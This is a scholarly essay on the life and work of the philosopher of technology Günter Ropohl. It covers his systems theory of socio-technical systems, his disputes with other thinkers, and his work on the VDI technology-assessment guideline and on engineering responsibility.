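# Günter Ropohl (1939–2017): from mechanical engineer to philosopher of technology

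## From Stuttgart engineer to Karlsruhe philosopher, 1939–1981

Günter Ropohl (1939–2017) was a German engineer who became a philosopher of technology. He took a doctorate in engineering at the University of Stuttgart in 1970, qualified as a philosopher at the University of Karlsruhe in 1978, and held a chair at the University of Frankfurt from 1981 to 2004. He became known in the German-speaking countries for arguing that machines and the people who make and use them belong to one system, that engineers should assess the consequences of a technology while they are still designing it, and that technology should be part of everyone's schooling. He was already working on all three ideas in Karlsruhe in the 1970s, although his training had prepared him for a career in manufacturing.

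### Mechanical engineering and philosophy at Stuttgart

Ropohl was born in Cologne on 14 June 1939 and studied mechanical engineering and philosophy at the same time at Stuttgart. His exact dates come from IxTheo's *Ropohl, Günter 1939-2017*, an authority record, the standard entry libraries use to tell one author from another. The best source for his degrees and Karlsruhe posts is Robertson-von Trotha (2009), in *60 Jahre Studium Generale und 20 Jahre Angewandte Kulturwissenschaft*, a volume of documents from the Karlsruhe programme that Ropohl helped to run. According to its short biography, he was a pupil of Max Bense, a Stuttgart philosopher who wrote on mathematics, information and aesthetics.

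How much Bense taught him is hard to judge. The introduction to *Allgemeine Technologie* (Ropohl 2009), the third edition of the book that began as his qualifying thesis in philosophy, opens with a sentence that Bense had published in 1949: "The world we inhabit is a technical world." Yet the preface of November 1978, which the later editions reprint, thanks three academic teachers by name, all of whom worked at Karlsruhe. Bense probably showed him that a philosopher could study technology, but the people who shaped what he said about it came later.

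In 1970 Stuttgart awarded him the Dr.-Ing. (*Doktor-Ingenieur*), the German research doctorate in engineering. His dissertation appeared as a book in 1971, titled *Flexible Fertigungssysteme* ("flexible manufacturing systems"). Its subject, named in the subtitle, was the automation of series production.

Factories of that period could automate easily only where they made one thing in very large numbers. A car maker would install a transfer line, a row of special machines that each performed a single operation on the same engine part. If the part changed, the car maker had to replace much of the line. Workshops with smaller orders relied on general-purpose lathes and milling machines. A skilled operator could make almost any part on them, but had to set up the machine again for each job while half-finished pieces waited. Series production, in batches of dozens or hundreds, fell between the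 two.

A flexible manufacturing system closes that gap. It joins several numerically controlled machine tools, which follow a stored programme, to a transport system that moves and stores workpieces between machines. A control computer assigns each part to a machine and loads the right programme. A new part then requires a new programme, but the machines stay where they are.

Nobody can design such an installation one machine at a time. A faster lathe doesn't raise output if the transport system can't supply it quickly enough, and a planned sequence of parts fails if one station breaks down and no other can take over its work. The designer has to describe every element by what enters it, what leaves it and how it connects to the others, but can decide later whether to use gears or circuits. People still do some tasks, such as clamping awkward pieces or finding faults, so the designer must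 also decide how to divide the work between them and the machines.

Ropohl's later philosophy applies the same way of describing things to whole organisations and societies. Two passages in *Allgemeine Technologie* make it reasonable to infer that the dissertation was the source of this philosophy. In the first, Ropohl remarked that new production technology, such as partly automated machines, had spared workers physical effort but had often worsened the psychological and social conditions of their work. In the second, Ropohl, who had already written a book on automating production, listed research questions he found interesting but meant to set aside, including how to measure a production plant's degree of automation. He wanted a model of technology as a whole first, because only then could anyone tell how much such questions mattered.

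### The Studium Generale

From 1972 to 1979 he was managing director of the Studium Generale at Karlsruhe, the oldest technical university in Germany. The library record and the Karlsruhe biography list no post for him between his doctorate in 1970 and 1972, and give no reason for his move. For most of his time as managing director, the biographical records list only his job title, so an account of his work in those years has to rely on what he and his colleagues wrote.

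A Studium Generale offers students of every subject lectures and seminars beyond their own field. German universities set up such programmes after the Second World War in response to the Nazi dictatorship, and Karlsruhe began its own in the winter of 1949/50. In the winter of 1972/73, just as Ropohl took up his post, the university senate made it a central institution outside the faculties, with a statute that gave it the task of the university's "self-reflection". In a 1975 essay that Robertson-von Trotha reprinted, Simon Moser, the philosopher who headed the programme, described a small operation with a head, a managing director, a secretariat and about twenty part-time lecturers, who together offered more than sixty hours of teaching a week. The faculties contributed about sixty more. Once a year some two thousand school-leavers came to find out what they could study. Attendance at the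 courses was voluntary, and Moser complained that crowded timetables left engineering students hardly any time for them.

Moser (born in 1901) was a Tyrolean who had written on William of Ockham and on Aristotle's theory of definition before he came to Karlsruhe in 1952. He firmly opposed modelling the programme on that of the Technical University of Berlin, which had required every student to take humanities courses in the hope of producing rounded personalities, and had since dropped the requirement. Moser thought the idea mistaken from the start. He argued that a thin layer of general culture could not cure specialisation, and that general questions had to arise from the specialist's own subject. In his view, philosophers should ask these questions as Socrates did, without claiming authority over other disciplines.

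This suited an engineer with a systems background rather well. In 1963 a senate commission had proposed that Karlsruhe build large joint research programmes on cybernetics and systems research, on the effects of technology, and on regional planning. The case for the first was that very different fields contain the same structures and can use the same mathematical models. Only regional planning got its institute, and twelve years later Moser still regretted the lost chance. He was hopeful about newer engineering subjects such as systems engineering and technical forecasting, and for more on them he referred readers to a 1974 essay by Ropohl and the philosopher Hans Lenk. Ropohl had also published a piece in English in 1973 on systems theory as a forecasting tool.

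In the 1978 preface, Ropohl recalled that he had helped Moser run the programme "in recent years" and that Moser had turned many working meetings into private philosophy lessons. He also called himself a wanderer between the "two cultures", the English writer C. P. Snow's phrase for the split between science and the humanities.

The dates given for Ropohl's headship differ. Robertson-von Trotha writes in her introduction that he succeeded Moser in 1977 and stayed until 1987. The list of heads at the back of the same volume ends Moser's term in 1977 but starts Ropohl's in 1979, with no one listed in between. Ropohl most likely ran the programme as managing director after Moser stepped down and received the title of head along with his professorship, although no document in the volume confirms this.

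### Linde, Lenk and the habilitation

The second teacher in the preface is Hans Linde, a Karlsruhe sociologist. Lenk (1999), in *Technological Responsibility and the Humanities*, credited Linde with the point that technical artefacts have a part in social reality, even a dominant one. Social scientists of the time had neglected artefacts and studied roles, norms and institutions. Ropohl wrote that Linde's thoughts on the sociology of technology had influenced the course of his investigation "quite essentially", and his chapter on the use of artefacts closes with a section on *Sachdominanz*, the dominance of things. From Linde he could learn that machines matter to sociology, an idea he needed if his theory was to cover more than factories. He dedicated the second edition to the memory of Linde and Moser.

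The third is Lenk, who had won an Olympic gold medal in the German men's eight at Rome in 1960 and then made his career in philosophy. According to Grunwald's *On the death of Hans Lenk* (2024), he was working on ethical questions of technology and the engineering profession as a professor at Karlsruhe by the early 1970s, and he practised the cooperation with engineers that others only called for. Ropohl's thanks to him are the most personal in the preface. Ropohl wrote that he owed it to Lenk, "in the intellectual as in the practical sense", that he had not ended up without an institutional home in academia.

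The habilitation is the German qualification after the doctorate, usually based on a second major thesis, and traditionally leads to a professorship. Engineering faculties often appointed professors without it because they could accept a record in industry instead, but humanities faculties normally required it. An engineer who wanted a chair in a philosophical subject therefore had to find a faculty that would accept his thesis, and technical universities had long had no such faculty. The Karlsruhe historian Walther Peter Fuchs complained in 1963, in an article that Robertson-von Trotha also reprinted, that the humanities at these universities were in practice barred from awarding doctorates and habilitations, which made their professors teachers "of lesser right". Karlsruhe did not have a separate faculty of humanities and social sciences until 1972. Lenk and Linde both belonged to it.

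In February 1978 this faculty accepted Ropohl's thesis, in the field of philosophy and sociology of technology. He worked criticisms from Lenk and Linde into the text before publishing it in 1979 as *Eine Systemtheorie der Technik*, "a systems theory of *Technik*". He had written it both to satisfy the examiners and to serve as a textbook, and admitted twenty years later that these purposes were hard to reconcile. Long passages of the first edition were there to protect him from scholarly criticism, and he cut or moved them when he revised the book. He also sounds somewhat nervous in the original preface, where he asks specialists in the many disciplines he had touched for leniency and claims the "courage for dilettantism" that an association of German university assistants had recommended as a scholarly virtue.

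The title uses the word *Technik*, which has no exact English equivalent. *Technik* and *Technologie* are both translated as "technology", and many Germans use them loosely, but Ropohl kept them apart. He used *Technik* to mean useful artefacts and the human activities of making and using them. A lathe is *Technik*, and so is the work of designing and operating it. *Technologie* is the science of *Technik*, as biology is the science of living things. In a 1984 paper on engineering education, which Robertson-von Trotha included in her volume, he objected that engineering courses dealt only with artefacts. He wrote that this view was not false, but "less than half the truth". He called the study of principles common to all *Technik* general technology, and the thesis was his attempt to lay its foundations.

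### A "Karlsruhe school"?

Ropohl became professor of the philosophy and sociology of technology at Karlsruhe in 1979. By then he and Lenk had been writing together for at least five years. The title of their 1974 essay, *Technik im Brennpunkt interdisziplinärer Reflexion* ("*Technik* as a focus of interdisciplinary reflection"), stated their programme. They also served together in working groups of the VDI (*Verein Deutscher Ingenieure*), the Association of German Engineers, which represents the profession and publishes technical guidelines. This work later led to a guideline on technology assessment and, alongside it, a joint book on ethics.

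With Moser and another Karlsruhe philosopher, Ernst Oldemeyer, they made up what Lenk called a "three or four-person team". Its publications won some recognition abroad, and outsiders began to speak of a "Karlsruhe school" of philosophy of technology. Lenk rejected the name, writing that there was no such school, "even minimally, at the institutional level".

His denial concerns institutions and leaves open whether the four shared a way of thinking. The facts support him on the institutional point. A mid-1950s plan for a centre to study the conditions and effects of technology came to nothing, and by 1999 a more recent plan had also come to nothing, despite favourable reviews from a state research commission. Karlsruhe never had a full teaching programme in the subject like those for the philosophy of science. When Ropohl left for Frankfurt in 1981, the university kept him on as acting head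 of the Studium Generale until Helmut Spinner took over in 1987. A school with an institutional base would hardly have needed a professor from another university to run its main forum for so long.

Intellectually, the label is easier to defend. All four distrusted the older philosophy of technology; Lenk described Moser as highly critical of it. They preferred to work with engineers on specific problems, and they treated technology as a social matter. But this shared attitude did not amount to a shared doctrine. The systems theory was Ropohl's own project, developed with help from a sociologist whom Lenk did not count as part of the team, while Lenk's general philosophy turned instead to the role of interpretation in all knowledge. "Karlsruhe circle" would describe them better, because they taught, published and sat on committees together but did not train followers in a single theory.

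Ropohl held the Karlsruhe chair for only two years, but the preface of 1978 suggests that his move to Frankfurt was less abrupt than it looks from the dates. In it he thanked, among others, the members of a group at the Hessian ministry of education that accompanied a distance-learning course in polytechnic education, and the staff of a project on the same subject at the University of Frankfurt. So he was working with the university on how to teach technology in schools at least three years before it gave him a chair.

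## Technology as a system of people and artefacts

In *Eine Systemtheorie der Technik* (1979), Ropohl wanted to describe every kind of technology, from the hand axe to the power station, in one set of terms that also covered the people who make and use it. For the second edition, with a preface dated December 1998, he moved "general technology" from the subtitle to the main title, *Allgemeine Technologie*. The third edition followed in 2009 with only light corrections. In its preface, Ropohl wrote that he was still convinced of the theory and that nothing published since had undermined its substance.

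### Beckmann's programme and Ropohl's premises

The name "general technology" was much older than the book. Johann Beckmann, a professor at Göttingen, had established *Technologie* as the name of a science in 1777, when he published a guide to crafts, factories and manufactories. Writers in this tradition mostly described one trade after another. In 1806 Beckmann proposed sorting the procedures of all trades by their purpose and treating the material as secondary. This would group grain mills with machines that crush ore. Ropohl revived the name because he admired this attempt to find order across the trades. He turned to systems theory for a common language.

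Ropohl began by stating three decisions that had guided him. First, he would model technology as a whole, in order to describe it rather than explain it. He compared the model to a search scheme with a place for every possible hypothesis about technology, including those nobody had yet proposed. Second, he assumed that people make their own technology, as they make their own history, so technical development can in principle be planned and controlled. Third, he held that science does not exist for its own sake, and he did not trust an "invisible hand" to match scholars' theories with society's problems.

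A reader can provisionally accept the model's scope and practical purpose, because they are choices about how to work. But the claim that people make their own technology could be false, and several well-known German thinkers believed it was.

### Four sets and four laws

Systems theory grew out of several fields in the 1930s and 1940s, including biology, control engineering and military planning, and its users meant different things by "system". Some meant a whole made of connected parts. Others meant a "black box" that turns inputs into outputs and whose inside they could ignore. Still others stressed that parts have parts of their own and that every system belongs to a larger one. Ropohl regarded these as three views of the same object and was surprised that nobody had combined them. *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems* (Ropohl, 1999) gives his own definition in English as S = {A, F,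 K, P}.

An AND circuit, one of the smallest working units in a computer, shows what the letters mean. Its output is on only when both inputs are on, just as a keyboard produces a capital A only when someone presses the A and shift keys together.

| Set | Meaning | AND circuit | Desktop computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Attributes: inputs, outputs and internal states | Two input signals and one output signal | Typed commands, electric power, the running program, the text on the screen |
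| F | Functions: how the attributes depend on one another | The output is on only if both inputs are on | Keystrokes become readable text |
| K | Parts | Two transistors and a light-emitting diode | Keyboard, central unit, storage, screen |
| P | Relations between the parts | Current must pass through both transistors to reach the diode | The connections that carry data between the units |

A and F describe the system from outside, while K and P describe it from inside. The definition has no separate symbol for hierarchy because one can treat any member of K as a system with its own four sets, or treat S itself as part of a larger system.

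Ropohl added four laws that hold for all systems. The circuit illustrates them too:

1. A system is more than the set of its elements. Two transistors and a diode lying in a drawer are the same elements, but they compute nothing.
2. The structure of a system determines its function. Transistors wired one behind the other give AND, while the same transistors side by side give OR.
3. Different structures can produce the same function, which Ropohl called equifunctionality. Konrad Zuse's computer of 1941 used electromechanical relays for its logic, the machines of the following years used vacuum tubes, and later ones used transistors.
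4. Nobody can describe a system completely on one level of the hierarchy. An engineer who knows every circuit in a computer still doesn't know why its owner is writing a letter. Ropohl called this the principle of excluded reductionism.

Ropohl regarded a system as a model, not as something found ready-made in the world. Like a map, it depicts something real but leaves most of it out, and what it includes depends on who needs it and for what.

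### Systems that act

The laws apply to a beehive as well as to a computer, so they explain little about technology until the model includes people. Ropohl added people through the "action system", a person, organisation or society that turns a starting situation into a final one according to goals. An action system works on matter, energy and information, and he divided it into three parts. In a bakery, the execution system kneads and bakes. The information system follows the recipe, watches the oven and deals with customers. The goal-setting system decides what to bake and for whom.

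The same division fits a single baker, a bakery with fifty employees and, more loosely, a whole society that has to feed itself. Ropohl needed all three levels because of excluded reductionism. For example, a baker's working day is hard to understand without knowing about the firm and the market and laws under which it operates.

Ropohl included machines in his account of action through the principle of equifunctionality, which holds that different structures can perform the same function. A mixer can knead dough in place of a person, and a thermostat can regulate the oven's temperature. In his view, artefacts could take over any function in an action except setting its goals. He saw this transfer of functions as another form of the division of labour. Societies had long divided work among professions, and now they also divided it between people and artefacts. An action system that relies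 on both is a socio-technical system. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London had coined the term around 1960, when they wanted industry to design machinery and working conditions together instead of fitting workers to existing machines. Ropohl extended it from the factory to all technology.

The model included both the people that engineers had left out and the artefacts that sociologists had left out. In the model, the mixer is part of the social arrangement from the start because it takes over a function that a person performed or could have performed.

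### The computer on the desk

For the second edition, Ropohl replaced a chapter of scholarly groundwork with an extended example, the personal computer. He chose it partly because the first personal computers went on sale in 1977, the year he finished the original manuscript.

Ropohl first treated the computer as a closed box, then described its parts. It has a central unit with a processor, a working memory and a control unit, and the processor contains chips with millions of circuits. He then moved outward from the single machine to the office network and the internet. He also considered the people who use computers, remarking that advertisements usually show the machines with nobody sitting at them, as if the information fell from the sky and the results flowed into nothing.

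Ropohl redrew the diagram to include a person. When someone writes a text, the writer decides what to say and presses the keys, while the computer stores, arranges and displays the words. In his view, neither writes the text alone. He called the pair socio-technical, not just human and technical, because the machine already contains other people's work. Programmers the writer will never meet have decided which commands exist and where to find them.

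Including the person raises different questions, such as whether the buyer can afford the computer, which Ropohl put at 500 to 1,000 euros in 2009, and fit it into an existing way of working. He complained at length about screens that stand too high and give people stiff necks, and about manuals that follow the programmer's logic instead of the user's task. The computer also depends on a power supply, repair services and training courses. Some of its effects are slight, such as the return of the footnote, which had begun to disappear in the age of the dictating machine, but others are hard to undo. A firm that dismisses its bookkeepers loses the people who could find the computer's mistakes, and Ropohl thought that the banking system would collapse if its computers stopped for a day or two.

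The example is convincing as description, and it shows how much a list of components leaves out. The formula adds rather little at this stage, since a careful observer could have noticed the stiff necks and the missing bookkeepers without set theory. The model contributes by making such observations part of the subject, so that an engineer cannot dismiss them as somebody else's business.

### What drives technology and what it changes

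Ropohl used the model to answer two old questions. The first was what drives technical development. If a new device always becomes part of a socio-technical system, its makers are also designing some human activity, whether they realise it or not. The makers themselves form an action system, usually a company, which depends on society for ideas, customers, money and laws. Scientific knowledge is necessary for this process but does not determine the result.

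The personal computer fits this answer well. Its makers combined electronic data processing, the typewriter keyboard and the television screen, all of which already existed. The corporation that dominated the market for large computers missed the opportunity, and one small and two medium-sized companies took it. A purely technical logic of improvement cannot explain their success, since the leading corporation had at least as much technical knowledge. Ropohl's model cannot explain it either. It shows where causes may lie, but he admitted that a complete theory would still have to work out how they interact.

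On the second question, why technology changes society, Ropohl wrote that "every invention is an intervention," because it replaces something people did or adds something they could not do before. His example was the pocket calculator. Its designers took a human ability, extracting square roots, and built it into a device. The ability became independent of any particular person, as a custom or a law is, and Ropohl called this process technical institutionalisation. People who buy the calculator acquire the ability by using it, even if they have never learned the method. He called this technical socialisation, because artefacts now pass on patterns of behaviour that people used to learn mainly from one another.

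The user thus relies on strangers' knowledge and sometimes on strangers' aims. Ropohl called this condition "alienation" and, unlike orthodox Marxists, thought it would exist no matter who owned the machines. He believed better understanding could relieve it but not remove it.

This account raises a difficulty for the premise that people make their own technology, since a bank that cannot run without computers is hardly free to give them up. Ropohl replied that artefacts do shape what people do, but that this does not put people under the control of a technology that follows its own laws, because people made the artefacts. His reply is sound for a society over several decades, since somebody made each of the decisions. It means much less to a typesetter whose trade has disappeared, because he could hardly resist the decisions of other people.

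### Against fate, technocracy and Luhmann

The philosopher Martin Heidegger held that human beings cannot master the essence of technology by their own efforts. Ropohl answered that people should in principle be able to master what they create. Heidegger also famously remarked that the essence of technology is nothing technical. In *Technikbegriffe zwischen Äquivokation und Reflexion*, Ropohl (2010) called this nonsense and asked whether the essence of philosophy was then nothing philosophical.

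The joke does not settle much, and the argument about mastery is too quick. People also create traffic jams and inflation, which nobody intends and no single person can stop. Ropohl knew this, and described technical change up to his own day as "more or less anarchic". His model establishes the more modest point that the difficulty lies in coordinating many actors. Laws and institutions might help with that, so the model removes one reason for thinking that nothing can be done.

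Ropohl made the same argument against the technocracy thesis, which the sociologist Helmut Schelsky had put forward in 1961. According to Schelsky, technology follows its own logic, and politicians and experts merely carry out what it requires. Critics on the left, such as Herbert Marcuse and Jürgen Habermas, agreed that technical rationality threatened human freedom but blamed the existing relations of power. Ropohl found both camps too sweeping. He thought technology more often served the economy than controlled society, and that the one real problem in the technocracy debate was the relation between expert knowledge and democratic decision-making. His model is more convincing than Schelsky's thesis here, because companies, ministries and customers are always behind the technology that Schelsky treated as acting by itself.

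Ropohl had to distinguish his systems theory from that of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who had made the term famous in Germany. Luhmann described society as a system whose elements are communications, not people, and machines have no obvious place among them. Ropohl's action system, by contrast, is someone or something that acts, and it works as well as communicates. He later remarked that no computer could make his coffee for him. When the sociologist Jost Halfmann tried to treat all technology as a medium of communication in Luhmann's sense, Ropohl found the idea plausible for computers but forced for cars and washing machines.

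By the late 1990s, a German reader who saw *Systemtheorie* on a cover would think of Luhmann. Ropohl therefore swapped the title and subtitle in the second edition. He explained in the preface that "a prominent sociologist" had brought the word into disrepute and that he did not want anyone to connect him with this "Luhmannism". He did not change the substance of the theory.

### Objections to the model

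Some critics complained that systems theory only translates what the disciplines already know into a more general vocabulary. Ropohl replied that even this would deserve credit, because specialists working together on a practical problem need a common language. His reply was fair, but he conceded much of the criticism. His most interesting claims, about institutionalisation and alienation, draw on sociology and Marx, and he acknowledged that nobody can deduce such content from the formal definitions.

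Other philosophers questioned Ropohl's concept of technology. His definition of *Technik* excludes techniques of prayer or mental arithmetic because they need no artefacts. Christoph Hubig, who had edited a guide to the classics of the field with him, thought this too narrow. For Hubig, technology is a medium, a space of possible means and ends, and the word "technical" describes an aspect of human action rather than a class of objects. Grunwald had reviewed the second edition of the book in *GÜNTER ROPOHL* (1999). In 2005 he and Yannick Julliard likewise argued that "technology" is a term for reflecting on action from a certain perspective, but they rejected Hubig's idea of a medium.

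In his 2010 essay Ropohl answered that one word need not have one meaning. The German *Hahn* means both a tap and a cockerel, and no sensible person looks for an essence they share. Meditating and driving a car seemed to him almost as unrelated. He also argued that possibilities exist only in people's imagination until somebody realises them. He countered Hubig's description of technology as "the art of the possible" with "the reality of the artificial".

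Ropohl's defence of his definition was sound, since he offered it only as a useful rule for using a word. Hubig had the stronger argument about possibility, and Ropohl's own chapter on computers supports it. In that chapter, Ropohl describes someone who receives a computer as a present, tries out the programs and discovers a use that had never occurred to him. The artefact came before the purpose and opened up a range of possible purposes, which is close to what Hubig meant by a medium.

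Nicole Karafyllis, a former student of Ropohl's, criticised the definition on different grounds. He had described technology as "counter-nature". In a 2004 essay for his sixty-fifth birthday, she reversed the phrase and described nature as counter-technology. Anyone who defines technology as what is not natural must also define nature, and is likely to define it as what is not technical. To avoid this circularity, she proposed treating natural and technical as features that the same thing can combine, and coined the word "biofact" for living things that people have partly made. Ropohl's 2010 essay contains no answer to her. An answer would have been useful, because he himself had pointed out that the landscapes conservationists want to protect are the product of centuries of farming. His model assigns each function to a person or an artefact, but a bred or genetically altered plant that grows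 by itself is neither.

A further objection came from Delft, though it was not aimed at Ropohl. Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004) do not cite him in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, and a footnote separates their subject from the older labour studies on which he had drawn. They criticise authors such as Thomas Hughes and Bruno Latour for treating people and things as similar nodes in one network. In their analysis, a person can have several roles. A pilot performs a function inside the aircraft that an autopilot can take over. A passenger is a user, and replacing passengers with "auto-passengers" would be absurd, because without users the aircraft has no purpose. Other people design the system from outside, and some of those working within it keep changing it.

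Ropohl largely escapes the charge of treating people and things alike, since in his theory machines never take over the setting of goals. But Kroes and colleagues also observed that a system as large as civil aviation has no agreed function. Airlines, passengers, governments and residents near airports want different things from it, and none of them can impose its view on the rest. This objection does apply to Ropohl, who described society as an action system with goals, like a person or a firm. The description fits a person well and a firm tolerably, but a society often has no common goal to put into the model, and the conflict over goals is then the most important thing to describe.

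Others have nevertheless found the model useful. Kornwachs (2021), in *Ist das Technik oder kann das weg?*, followed Ropohl's approach to ask which technologies a society can give up again. He argued that a device works only within an "organisational shell". For a refrigerator this may be no more than a paid electricity bill, but a car needs roads, fuel, spare parts, traffic law and driving lessons. Kornwachs therefore distinguished between withdrawing a component, a subsystem, the shell and the whole technology, and asked in each case whether people can switch it off, dismantle it and dispose of it, with or without a replacement. A pilot, for example, can switch off an autopilot and fly by hand. He classed the internet as strongly irreversible because so much of the world's communication depends on it, although an engineer who looked only at its cables and servers would judge it fairly easy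 to dismantle.

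## Engineering responsibility and the VDI guideline on technology assessment

Ropohl held that people make their own technology, so he had to say who should be responsible for the results. He worked on this question as a philosopher and as a committee member of the VDI, which published guideline 3780, *Technikbewertung* ("technology assessment"), in March 1991. It is the most practical text he helped to write. His own writings on ethics are less hopeful, because as he looked more closely at how engineers work, he came to think that each of them could be responsible for less.

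### His part in the VDI

Lenk, who took part himself, is the best witness. He recalled in 1999 that all four members of the Karlsruhe team had belonged "at various times" to the VDI's group on people and technology (*Mensch und Technik*), and that the guideline had taken more than a dozen years of committee work, which must therefore have begun by about 1979. Ropohl may well have belonged to the committee by 1978, but Lenk does not date his membership.

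The title page of the bilingual edition of the VDI's *Technikbewertung* (September 2000) names only a committee on the foundations of technology assessment. Neither the title page nor Lenk's account records that Ropohl chaired the committee or that the VDI made him an honorary member.

Tributes credit Ropohl with a formative role in the guideline, and its wording supports this. The preface, published in English in the VDI's *Technology assessment* (2000), defines technology almost exactly as he defined *Technik* and calls artefacts "object systems", his own term.

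### Eight values and no ranking

The guideline defines technology assessment as the systematic study and evaluation of a technology's conditions, consequences and alternatives. The committee wrote for everyone who takes part in decisions about technology, including politicians and the people affected, but especially for engineers, scientists, planners and managers. The VDI normally presents its guidelines as recognised rules that let a professional be sure of acting correctly, but this one makes "no claims to provide instant prescriptions" and instead offers shared terms, an account of values, and chapters on methods and institutions.

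The chapter on values is the best known. Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Begriffsbestimmungen aus dem Glossar der VDI-Richtlinie*, a teacher-training handout from Baden-Württemberg, reproduces the eight values and their subdivisions, some of which appear here:

| Value | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Functioning | Feasibility, accuracy, reliability, service life |
| Economic efficiency | Low costs, profit, the firm's survival and growth |
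| Prosperity | Meeting needs, full employment, fair distribution |
| Safety | Physical integrity, survival, low risk |
| Health | Well-being, life expectancy, less strain at work and at home |
| Environmental quality | Protecting landscapes and species, saving resources, cutting emissions |
| Personal development | Freedom of action, creativity, privacy |
| Quality of society | Participation, solidarity, cultural identity, justice |

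The committee also defined how goals and values can relate to one another. Two goals compete if pursuing one makes the other harder to reach, and they are indifferent if it does not. One goal can also serve as a means to another, or form part of a more general one.

The chapter on methods distinguishes types and phases of assessment and has an annex of selected methods. In *Technikbewertung* (1996), Lenk and Matthias Maring, his colleague at Karlsruhe, added that a single study before production starts is not enough and that assessment should accompany a product from planning until its withdrawal from service. They found the chapter on institutions rather summary, but agreed with its main idea that a democracy needs several centres of assessment. They had in mind centres in industry, government, universities and the engineers' own associations. The committee also proposed commissions for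 engineering ethics.

Lenk and Maring used the Ford Pinto, an American small car of the 1970s, as an example of a bad assessment. Its petrol tank could tear open in a rear-end collision. According to the figures they reproduce, the company counted 180 deaths by burning at 200,000 dollars each, 180 injuries at 67,000 dollars each and 2,100 destroyed cars at 700 dollars each, and so valued preventing all this at about 49.5 million dollars. An improvement at 11 dollars a vehicle would have cost about 137 million dollars for 11 million cars and 1.5 million trucks, so on these figures it did not pay. Since the calculation includes trucks, it can't have concerned the Pinto alone.

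In the guideline's terms, economic efficiency conflicts with safety here. The company's calculation hides this conflict by converting deaths into dollars before the comparison. An engineer who uses the list of values has to consider safety separately, and will probably notice prosperity as well, since a cheap car is useful to people with little money. But the list doesn't specify which value should take priority. Lenk and Maring held that the right to life comes before any calculation of benefit, and they complained that the guideline's values were too general to settle such cases. The German standard DIN 31000 is more definite, requiring designers to put safety before economic considerations in cases of doubt.

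Ropohl defended the committee's restraint, writing that the guideline kept to scientific description and only recorded which values society recognises. Grunwald (2000), in a review of *Normative Technikbewertung*, a collection of essays on the guideline, objected that the fact that people accept a value does not imply that they ought to. Assessors may start from accepted values under certain conditions, in his view, but otherwise they have to argue for the values themselves. His objection is strong because people usually ask for an assessment when they already disagree. Still, if a committee of engineers and philosophers had ranked the values for everybody, it would have claimed an authority that nobody had given it.

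### In the design office or in parliament

Technology assessment began largely as advice to politicians. In 1972 the US Congress set up an office for it, whose experts studied how new technologies might affect society and reported to the members. Ropohl sharply criticised the early approaches for concentrating on consequences and policy advice instead of helping to shape the technology itself.

In a manuscript that Lenk and Maring cite, Ropohl pointed out that companies make most technology and private households are its main users. Politicians have a limited part in either activity, so he expected any purely political attempt to steer technology to fail. He wanted science, politics, law, business and culture to steer it together.

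He also thought that engineers had a duty because they know about a new technology before anyone else. He argued this in a chapter for Maring's *Verantwortung in Technik und Ökonomie* (2009), a volume of lectures given at Karlsruhe. Engineers can list the side effects of a technical principle, such as noise or electromagnetic fields, and ask whether people should have to put up with them. Nobody needs special training to see that a railway line should not run past bedroom windows. If engineers can't judge an effect, such as whether a device's radiation harms the body, they act responsibly by voicing their suspicion and pressing for experts to examine it.

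His other example, the mobile phone, is less convincing. Ropohl thought the engineers who first saw its potential could have imagined the "epidemic telephonitis" that followed and the need for rules about where people may make calls. Perhaps they could have, but in the same chapter he argued that the makers of a device with many functions cannot foresee what its users will do with it, and the mobile phone soon became such a device.

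The case for advising politicians is stronger than Ropohl's criticism suggests. Grunwald argued that engineers have limited influence on technical development and work for their firms, not for the common good. He thought a society's values may belong less in products than in the laws and other conditions under which firms develop them, and politicians decide on these. The Pinto illustrates this, though it is not Grunwald's example. A firm that spends 11 dollars more on each car may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but a safety regulation applies to both. Parliaments also have a mandate that engineers lack, and Ropohl himself warned that an engineer who made private values the general standard would risk "technocratic presumption".

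By 2009 Ropohl wanted a synthesis of engineering ethics and technology assessment, but he admitted that it existed only in theory. His own railway example shows the division of labour, since engineers can make the train quieter but a public authority has to decide where the line runs. Advice to politicians often comes too late to change a design, as Ropohl argued, but Grunwald was also right that a better design cannot replace a political decision.

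### What one engineer can answer for

In 1950, influenced by the Second World War, the VDI held a conference on engineers' responsibility. Heine writes in *Technik, Techniker und Verantwortung im 20. Jahrhundert in Deutschland* (2016) that "responsibility" became the usual word for moral problems only from the 1970s, helped by Hans Jonas's *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979). Ropohl and Lenk wanted to make the word more precise. In 1987 they edited *Technik und Ethik*, an anthology in which Lenk set out the different kinds of responsibility. In their introduction they described ethics as the critical study of a society's existing morality. Ropohl's own book *Ethik und Technikbewertung* followed in 1996. He reused passages from it in his 2009 chapter because he thought its analyses still held.

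The chapter opens with the Berlin Congress Hall, where part of the roof collapsed 23 years after construction, killing one person and injuring four. An engineer who had played a leading part in the project and had been head of prestressed concrete development at one of the building firms had known since 1973 that the structure needed repairs. He warned the firm's board several times, in conversation and in writing, and the firm told him to keep quiet. The atmosphere at work grew so bad that he took early retirement under a labour-court settlement. He never went public, out of loyalty to the firm and concern for his field's reputation.

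Ropohl split responsibility into seven questions to work out what an engineer can answer for: who is responsible, for what act, for which consequences, by what standard, before whom, when, and in what way. He gave three possible answers to each, which makes 2,187 combinations. One is legal liability, in which a court holds an individual to account, under state law and after the event, for the foreseeable consequences of an action. Speeches about the responsibility of engineers usually concern another, in which the individual thinks ahead and answers to conscience under moral rules. The scheme doesn't settle any argument by itself, but it shows how much such speeches leave out, including the possibility that companies or society as a whole are responsible.

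Ropohl did think individual engineers could do something. They can keep up with their field, obey technical law, examine a project's purpose and look for better alternatives. If they find no acceptable version, they should give the project up. He did not count merely doing what an employer expects as moral responsibility, since members of the Mafia also have well-defined duties.

Ropohl also described the limits on an individual engineer's ability to take responsibility. The designer of a diesel engine can't always know whether a customer will put it in a bulldozer or in a missile launcher. Dozens or hundreds of specialists may work on one product, so afterwards nobody can say who should have thought of a side effect. Some effects, such as traffic jams, appear only when many people use a product at once. More than three quarters of German engineers were employees or civil servants, who had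 to follow instructions and keep their employers' secrets.

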